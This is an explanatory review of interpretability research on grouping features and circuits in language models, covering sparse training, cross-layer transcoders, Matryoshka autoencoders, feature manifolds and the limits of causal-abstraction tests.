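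The decomposition shows in more detail how the known classes communicate, but it has gaps. Head 5.5 has a part for "token following a name", although the circuit needs the more specific "token after John". Cao and colleagues only partly understand several other parts that behave alike. They also had the published circuit as a guide, which they wouldn't have for a new behaviour. The decomposition has 442,368 parts, far more than anyone can read, so someone still has to group them.

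### Training for fewer connections

Training can also make a network easier to divide into parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections.

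For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that still performs the task well when every other node is set to its average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of an ordinary model that predicts code equally well. Ablating the few nodes in a circuit severely reduced performance on its task.

One circuit with 12 nodes and 9 edges determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes the two types. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

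The four main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. The circuit is small but not isolated, so a measure such as the normalised cut might not identify it as a module. Gao and colleagues find the low total encouraging, because a researcher could inspect 41 connections without knowing the task in advance.

A second circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly, which is what happened. Long lists also caused this error in ordinary models of similar ability.

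Even with these circuits, Gao and colleagues had to merge nodes by hand in a few cases, combining ones that seemed redundant into a single rescaled node. They warn that this can hide superposition, though they think it was harmless here. They interpreted three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

The main drawback is lower capability. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant makes circuits smaller and predictions better. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones.

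*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually. This was not true of Pythia-70M, an ordinary model used as a control. The interpretable structure therefore seems to come at least partly from the sparse training, and finding it in these models doesn't show that ordinary networks have it.

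Gao and colleagues have tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Small networks called bridges translate between the two models' activations before every attention block and MLP, and the training rewards combinations of sparse and dense layers that reproduce the dense model's output. If this works well, researchers could use circuits in the sparse model to explain the dense one, but the results so far are preliminary.

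## Can coarser units be learned instead of grouped afterwards?

Sparse training makes a model's connections easier to read but produces a different, weaker model. A less demanding option is to leave the model unchanged and train a better dictionary, with features that already have the right level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues call their supernodes an ad hoc workaround for features that are too specific. They expect a real solution to need dictionaries that contain both general and specific features. Researchers have tried nesting general and specific features, merging features across layers, and describing a family of features by one continuous quantity.

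### Merging across layers

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merges some features during training, because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from an input token to the output had 3.7 steps with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT. Shorter paths also make tracing more reliable, because a researcher can't follow a chain of seven Copenhagen features back to the prompt if the dictionary lacks any one of them.

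The training objective encourages this merging. Besides the reconstruction error, it includes a penalty on active features:

penalty = λ Σ_i tanh(c × ‖d_i‖ × a_i),

where a_i is the activation of feature i, d_i is the list of its output vectors for all layers joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. Four output vectors of length 1 give d_i a length of √4 = 2, while four separate features would have lengths that add up to 4. Writing to extra layers is therefore cheap, whether those layers repeat a concept or compute something new from it.

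*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the problem on a small network that computes a known Boolean function. The network's first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A CLT reproduced the outputs perfectly without any active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, so the two-step calculation looked like one step. However, the network has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table like this unusually easy to learn.

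The evidence from language models is preliminary. One test traced how Gemma-2 2B recites the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. Single-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering these features changed the verb's form in both the MIT licence and an invented one. The CLT graph had no such features and ran mostly from early token features to "sell", as if the model had memorised the text. The CLT graph also hides the loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features, which raises the same doubt about whether it shows the steps the model uses.

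CLTs do produce smaller graphs in newer models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) compared graphs for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N" in a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The CLT needed fewer features than single-layer transcoders to account for the same share of influence. Adding a linear map from each MLP's input to its output reduced the number further, since features no longer had to represent the linear part of the MLP. But a CLT needs output vectors for every pair of layers, so its size grows with the square of the number of layers. The team trained CLTs for only the two smallest of the five Gemma 3 models.

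Training a dictionary on several layers does not guarantee that its features combine information from them. *fmxcoders* examines crosscoders, which learn one set of features from the activations of several layers. The output vectors of a standard crosscoder feature are spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers determine whether the feature fires. Many of these features detect surface patterns such as digits.

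### Keeping general features alongside specific ones

Merging across layers does not prevent feature splitting. A related problem, feature absorption, is harder to notice. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a sparse autoencoder with 300 features, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In one with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own feature.

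Absorption happens because training rewards having few active features. If the output vector for the "Lily" feature already includes the direction for female words, the general feature for female words doesn't need to be active too. Someone who checks the general feature on a sentence about Lily will then find it inactive, and may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name. An attribution graph could omit the general feature for the same reason, and grouping can't restore it, since it only combines features already in the graph. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries.

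Bussmann and colleagues' solution is the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. It puts the features in a fixed order and requires the first m of them to reconstruct the activations without the rest, for several values of m. The training loss is

L(x) = Σ_m ‖x − (b + Σ_{i≤m} f_i(x) d_i)‖² + α L_aux,

where x is the vector of activations, f_i(x) is the activation of feature i, d_i is its output vector, b is a constant vector, and α L_aux is a standard auxiliary term. For Gemma-2 2B, the values of m were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

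Suppose the feature for female words is among the first 2,048 and the "Lily" feature is number 40,000. If the female-words feature doesn't fire on "Lily", the first four reconstructions have no "Lily" feature to compensate, and the error in each adds to the loss. The female-words feature therefore has to keep firing on "Lily".

To measure absorption, the researchers tested whether features represent the first letter of a word, since the correct answer is always known. They trained a classifier on the raw activations to find the direction for each letter, then identified the matching features. Absorption occurs when these features fail to activate on a word that starts with their letter and a feature for that specific word activates instead. The table compares dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B that average 40 active features per token.

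| Measure | Matryoshka | Standard (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance of activations explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. The large drop in absorption is well worth the extra time, but the first letter of a word is an unusually simple concept. Bussmann and colleagues also tested individual dictionaries, not circuits, so it's unclear how much less grouping an attribution graph would need.

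The nesting also doesn't assign specific features to general ones. Nothing in the loss links "Lily" to female words, so a reader still has to find that connection and choose a level of detail. The levels depend on the researchers' choice of m. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that training again, or with a different sparsity, may not produce the same general features.

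Google DeepMind (2025) used Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2, a set of open dictionaries for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It reports that this training helps sparse autoencoders find more useful concepts, but McDougall and colleagues list as an open question in the technical paper whether it resolves feature splitting.

They also tried using the nesting to merge features across layers. They started a multi-layer dictionary with the most general features from each layer's dictionary, but many of these represented nearly the same concept in different layers. To avoid these duplicates, they went through the layers in order. Whenever they chose a feature, they excluded the features in later layers whose input weights best matched its output vector.

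### Breaking features into features

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for general concepts inside existing features. They trained a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the output vectors of the first. The meta-SAE represented 49,152 features of GPT-2 small using 2,304 meta-features, about four of which were active per feature. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that begin with a capital E.

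Features that share a meta-feature form a natural group, and one feature can belong to several groups. This fits the way people build supernodes, since the Einstein feature might belong with scientists on one prompt and with Germany on another. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the output vectors. Given descriptions of a feature's meta-features, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The groups also depend only on output vectors, which were not enough when Ameisen and colleagues tried to cluster features automatically.

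Training a smaller dictionary to get general features can lose information as well as describe it more coarsely. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 features and found that 657 features in the larger one, including one that detects the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smaller one. Adding such features to the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, so they carried information it had missed. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is right for every task.

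### Replacing a family of features with one quantity

Some features belong together because they mark different values of the same quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens without character counts. It has to compute the length of the current line, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

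The researchers started with an attribution graph for a passage where the next word, "aluminum", is too long for the line. One feature on the last word fired when the line had roughly 35–55 characters, and another fired at roughly 45–65. To find similar features, they wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged each feature's activation at every character count. The activations of ten features rose and fell smoothly over overlapping ranges, with two features active at a time for most counts.

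This pattern suggested that the features were points along a continuous curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's state after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six directions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. In these six dimensions, the averages formed a twisting curve, which researchers call a feature manifold. Reconstructions from the ten features alone followed the curve closely.

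Two interventions tested whether the model uses it. Removing the subspace that contains the curve made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. The second intervention changed the count the model had stored, which was 42 in the aluminum passage:

h_new = h − μ(42) + μ(c),

where h is the model's state and μ(c) is the average state for a count of c. Changing c altered whether the model broke the line, and it was enough to make the change within the six dimensions.

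The character count therefore behaves like a high-level variable whose value is the nearest point on the curve. This evidence is weaker than a high interchange intervention accuracy would be, because the substitution used only one passage.

The total activation of the ten features would be a worse variable, because it could be the same at 50 characters and at 100.

The curve also makes the next step of the computation easier to understand. The model represents line width on a second curve, and some attention heads rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Before the rotation, the cosine similarity between points on the two curves is at most about 0.25. Afterwards, it is close to 1 for the points that line up. These heads therefore attend to the previous line break when the current line is almost full, whatever the width. Describing this with separate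 features would require a connection for each relevant pair of count and width features.

One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads that align the curves at different offsets. It then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. The model represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

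Gurnee and colleagues also used their findings to interfere with the model's predictions. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum passage diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which previously had a probability of 79%. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

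The researchers describe the extra detail in a list of features as a "complexity tax", which the curve reduces. But they call their result "an existence proof more than a general recipe". Their first attempt used probes and patching without features, and it failed because they did not know which quantities to look for. The approach also works best for quantities with an obvious scale. It is much less clear what curve would represent a concept such as "harmful request", and the researchers still relied on ordinary features for the semantic parts of the line-break task.

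### Circuit research in 2026

None of these approaches seems to have replaced manual supernodes in the circuit research published in 2026. In August, Patel and colleagues still described grouping by hand as the default last step of circuit tracing, and their pipeline uses single-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues also describe supernodes as manual groups, and their method works with neurons. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses single-layer transcoders and has human experts derive the final circuit. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) uses single-layer transcoders for Qwen-3 models. These papers are a small sample of the year's work, but they show that manual grouping and single-layer features remain common.

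Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have come closest to regular use in circuit tracing. By August 2025, a review on Neuronpedia listed two public libraries that supported them and a GPT-2 study by the company Goodfire. But merging across layers still left Ameisen and colleagues with many CLT features, which they grouped into supernodes by hand.

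## Do groupings describe the model or the researcher's account of it?

Building supernodes, setting a pipeline's thresholds and proposing a high-level algorithm all involve choices that the model doesn't determine. Another researcher could choose differently and still get groups that pass the usual tests, so the groups might reflect the researchers more than the model. Experiments show that each of these tests can mislead in this way, though a few groupings have passed several different ones.

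### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Nobody can list every way of grouping the parts of a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search almost completely. One has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

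The researchers searched in both directions that people use on larger models. Starting from circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activations. Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

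The study found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 valid labellings each, for a total of 45,543 labellings. It also found 159 perfect matches between groups of neurons and the steps of an algorithm, including some for each of the two algorithms.

One neuron can have several labels. Suppose its activation is the sum of two binary inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", but an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5.

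Wider networks had even more explanations. Increasing from two neurons per hidden layer to five raised the median number of labelled circuits from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

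These counts probably exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a spare neuron. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. Still, they could not narrow the explanations to one by preferring the simplest. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

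### When are two explanations the same?

Some of these explanations may be the same explanation in different forms, just as Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with different edges that did the same job. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

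Their test compares two networks without anyone having to describe what either one does. It makes variants of each network by changing only parts outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then checks whether the first network's hidden states are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the second network. If the two networks work the same way, the variant should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1, while a variant that is always closer gives a score of 0.

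Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They trained 100 networks to implement each program. Networks trained on the same program scored high. The sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting and counting programs averaged 0.01. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged only 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

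Scores in the middle of the range are hard to interpret. GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction scored 0.48 against its identification of parts of speech, higher than the average score among the sorting programs.

The definition also doesn't resolve the XOR case. Two algorithms can both fit one network without being equivalent, because some other network fits only one of them. Researchers can therefore use the definition to remove duplicates from a list of explanations, but not to determine which of the remaining ones describes the network.

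### Maps that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction needs an alignment map, which says what part of a network's state encodes each variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) allows only rotations of the state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible map, however complicated. They proved that there is then always a map that matches any algorithm to any network, under five assumptions:

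- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that leads to it.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The map in the proof works much like a lookup table. Each input has its own state, so the states used in a swap determine the original inputs and therefore the answer the algorithm would give. The map can then send the network to a state that leads to that answer, since every answer has one. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

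They also trained small reversible neural networks as such maps. For the IOI task, their algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. The flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters. An untrained model has no method for solving the task, so the map must have supplied the method. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

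The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map fitted the model almost perfectly at every step, including the first. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance, as we would want from a measure of what the model has learned.

A flexible map can also hide where a variable is. In a small network that judges whether two pairs show the same relation, rotations found the intermediate comparisons much better in the early layers than in the third. With flexible maps, this difference disappeared.

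The theorem doesn't apply directly to supernodes, because nobody trains a neural network to draw them. But choosing a new criterion for each group and leaving out most of the features also gives people a lot of freedom, and nobody has measured how much.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests three partial safeguards against maps complicated enough to pass any test. Researchers can require groups that don't overlap, penalise maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervene on several variables at once.

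### Does a good explanation have to predict something new?

Long before anyone studied language models, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if almost any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, it becomes trivial to say that a system carries out a computation. Geiger and colleagues regard the 2025 theorem as an even stronger version of this argument. They accept it, but still defend causal abstraction.

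Their defence is to separate implementing an algorithm from explaining behaviour. If some map fits, they are willing to say the network implements the algorithm, because someone could use the map to control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But this doesn't make the algorithm a good explanation. We see only a small sample of what a model does, and we usually want to know how it will behave in other situations or after further training, so a good explanation has to help us predict that.

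For example, a child might correctly judge that a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation because the items in each pair match. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work for arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, that explanation was too general.

Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Jing Huang's team used only linear maps to find variables in language models. These variables helped predict whether a model would handle an altered version of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

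The experiments with flexible maps partly support this defence. The flexible IOI map had a low IIA when the training and test sentences contained different names, and a map that works only for names from its training sentences is not a discovery about the model. However, the map did work on new sentences with familiar names, so researchers still have to decide how different the test cases should be from the training sentences.

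Another part of the defence is weaker. Geiger and colleagues say that even a reversible network with many layers could not learn the required maps, which would make the theorem less of a practical worry. But this failure occurred with only one of the three algorithms for comparing pairs, the one that starts by copying the first object. The flexible maps fit the other two and the IOI algorithm almost perfectly.

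Prediction also doesn't always single out one grouping, because two groupings can predict new cases equally well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simple algorithms are a good guess, since learning seems to favour compact solutions. That may often be right, but simplicity was not enough to choose between groupings in the XOR networks.

### Interventions that work for the wrong reason

A swap can also succeed by a route that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how this happens in a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is

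0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x.

The third unit carries the signal. The first unit changes with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and swap in the values from x = 5, but only along the direction halfway between h1 and h2. The two states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h3 would give the same output. The result suggests that the chosen direction carries x, but the swap worked by activating h2, which is otherwise inactive.

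Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in an MLP layer that, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes little to the circuit. For comparison, they found another in the residual stream, just after the S-inhibition heads. They then removed the part of each direction that the MLP or the rest of the model doesn't use, which corresponds to h1 in the small network.

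| What they swapped | Fall in the logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher than the right one on average. Removing the ignored part eliminates most of the effect of the direction in the MLP layer but very little of the effect of the one in the residual stream. Swapping the whole MLP layer also has less effect than swapping one direction inside it, which is another warning sign.

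In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, they removed the ignored part of h3, the unit that carries the signal. The swap from x = 1 to x = 5 then gave an output of only 1.8.

That number depends on whether the direction is rescaled. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues left it short. If we stretch it back to length 1, as swapping along a direction normally requires, the state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in such a small example, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions.

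Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on the GPT-2 results. They treat an IIA of 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure, because it is far below the model's accuracy on the task. Makelov and colleagues argue that one component among several can matter even if it rarely changes the answer alone, so they consider a consistent fall of almost half in the logit difference significant. Wu and colleagues answer that the logit difference can halve when a model's confidence in a name drops only from 50.5% to 50.25%.

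The two sides also disagree about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues consider such directions simple facts about how networks represent information. Both sides accept the direction in the residual stream, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. Geiger co-wrote the reply and later co-authored the conference version of the paper it criticises.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in which both directions are active in normal use. The paper describes a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. One direction in the model's state separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The model never uses gender to choose the verb, but a map can join the two directions so that swapping "man" for "woman" changes "is" to "are".

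This invented case is easy to catch because, in an ordinary run, the model writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". But Sutter and colleagues report that DAS also found such false features in real models, on subject-verb agreement and two-digit addition. The maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. Allowing only linear maps therefore prevents the lookup tables of the 2025 theorem but not every false match.

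Supernodes could have the same weakness, because steering a group by a large factor may change the output through a route the model does not otherwise use.

### Plausible labels on random networks

People also trust a group because its label makes sense. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how far a sensible label justifies that trust. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then judged from each description alone whether highlighted words in a text activate the feature.

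In Pythia 6.9B, the trained and random versions scored about the same. As a control, the researchers ran a trained model but gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was larger in small models such as Pythia 70M, so the scores are more informative for some models than for others.

A label like "the word 'Texas'" can accurately describe a feature of a random model, even though the model has learned nothing. Each word still produces its own pattern of activity in the network, and an autoencoder can pick that pattern out. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many different words activate each feature. Features of random models mostly fired on one word or a few, while features of trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers.

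Labels for single words are therefore the weakest evidence, because a random network could plausibly contain a feature for "Dallas" but seems unlikely to contain one that prepares it to name a capital.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports label scores that do distinguish between models. Neurons in a model with sparse activations scored 0.866 on average, compared with 0.565 for an ordinary model and 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. Guessing would score 0.5. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because all these models were trained. The scores can show that one set of units is easier to describe than another, but not that the units do anything the model has learned.

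### What would count as evidence for a grouping?

These problems call for different tests, so a convincing grouping should pass more than one.

**The grouping beats matched random groups.** The random groups should have the same number of members in the same layers, and the researchers should search just as hard for settings that make them work. This comparison is needed because many interventions damage a model's answer no matter which features they target.

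**The grouping predicts the results of interventions that nobody used to build it.** If a researcher chose the group's members by looking at ablations, another ablation adds little evidence. A swap that should produce a particular new answer is a stronger test, because the grouping is much less likely to predict that answer correctly by accident.

**The grouping holds on new prompts.** Researchers should choose its members, or a rule for choosing them, before they see the new prompts. The flexible IOI map failed this test when the names changed.

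The most direct way to test whether a grouping comes from the researcher is to see if other people or methods also find it. The comparison should cover each group's members as well as its label, because two people could both draw a "Texas" group and fill it with different features.

The table applies these tests to some of the groupings that researchers have published.

| Grouping | Beats random groups | Predicts other interventions | Holds on new prompts | Found again |
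|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head classes for IOI | Yes, but the groups are loose | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Hand-made Dallas supernodes | Yes, in one test on Gemma | Yes | Partly | Not tested directly |
| Probe-prompting supernodes | Yes for states and books | Partly | Makes new groups for each prompt | One indirect comparison |
| Supernodes from written descriptions | Only on tests of labels | Partly | Makes new groups for each prompt | Not shown |
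| ADAG clusters | Not shown | Mixed | Not shown | Not shown |
| Curve for counting characters | Not shown | Yes | Not shown for the swap | By two methods from one team |

The IOI head classes are the best supported grouping, partly because several of them also appeared in a different task. But the signals between the heads change with the order of the names in the prompt, and the label for one class was too narrow.

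Wu and colleagues also found two of the S-inhibition heads by a different method. They used DAS to look for the order of the names in the combined output of all the heads in layer 8, then left out one head at a time. The IIA fell most when they left out head 8.6 or 8.10, the two S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in that layer. But together these two heads reached an IIA of less than 20%, and Wu and colleagues concluded that all the heads in the layer contribute. The class therefore has the right main members, but its boundary is less sharp than a list of heads suggests.

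The hand-made Dallas supernodes did well on swaps that weren't used to build them, and those for Gemma did clearly better than the same features with shuffled labels. The automatic supernodes did about as well as the hand-made ones, but Birardi and Paulo didn't check whether the two methods had chosen the same features. They also picked the best settings for each pair of states after seeing the results, so probe prompting gets only partial credit for its swaps in the table.

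No published study seems to have had several people group the same attribution graph independently. The experiment would take only 50 to 100 hours of work if five people each annotated the same ten graphs, at one to two hours per graph. Researchers could then count the pairs of features that two people both put in the same group and compare that count with the number expected by chance.

Agreement between automatic methods can be misleading, because the methods may share a source of error. Two pipelines that use the same transcoder will both miss whatever it fails to capture. Language models may also have memorized published answers, as Claude had with the IOI heads. Finding the same group with a transcoder trained from a different random start would be more convincing.

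### Can a grouping be useful without being unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation need not be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different terms but give identical predictions, and nobody has to choose between them. In the same way, a researcher might accept any grouping that helps to predict or control a model. Geiger and colleagues hold that what makes an explanation good depends on what its users want to know.

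This is a reasonable position for many purposes. Someone who only wants to stop a model from naming Texas cities can use one large "Texas" group or three smaller ones, as long as the intervention works and doesn't damage other answers.

Claims about how a model reaches an answer need more evidence than the effect of ablating a group. ADAG put neurons for Dallas and Texas into one cluster, while Lindsey and colleagues drew two separate groups. The models and units were different, but suppose both groupings were available for the same model. Ablating either the merged cluster or the separate groups could make the answer "Austin" less likely, so that test would not favour either grouping. Yet the merged cluster shows a single step from the city to the state capital, whereas the separate groups include an earlier step in which the model identifies the state.

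Another experiment does distinguish the two groupings. If the state is a separate step, replacing only the "Texas" features with "California" features should produce "Sacramento", even with the "Dallas" features unchanged. If the "Dallas" and "Texas" features are merged into one cluster, researchers can't make this swap or predict its result. The swap worked in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a good reason to prefer the separate groups in that model, even if other divisions of the features would predict the same answer.
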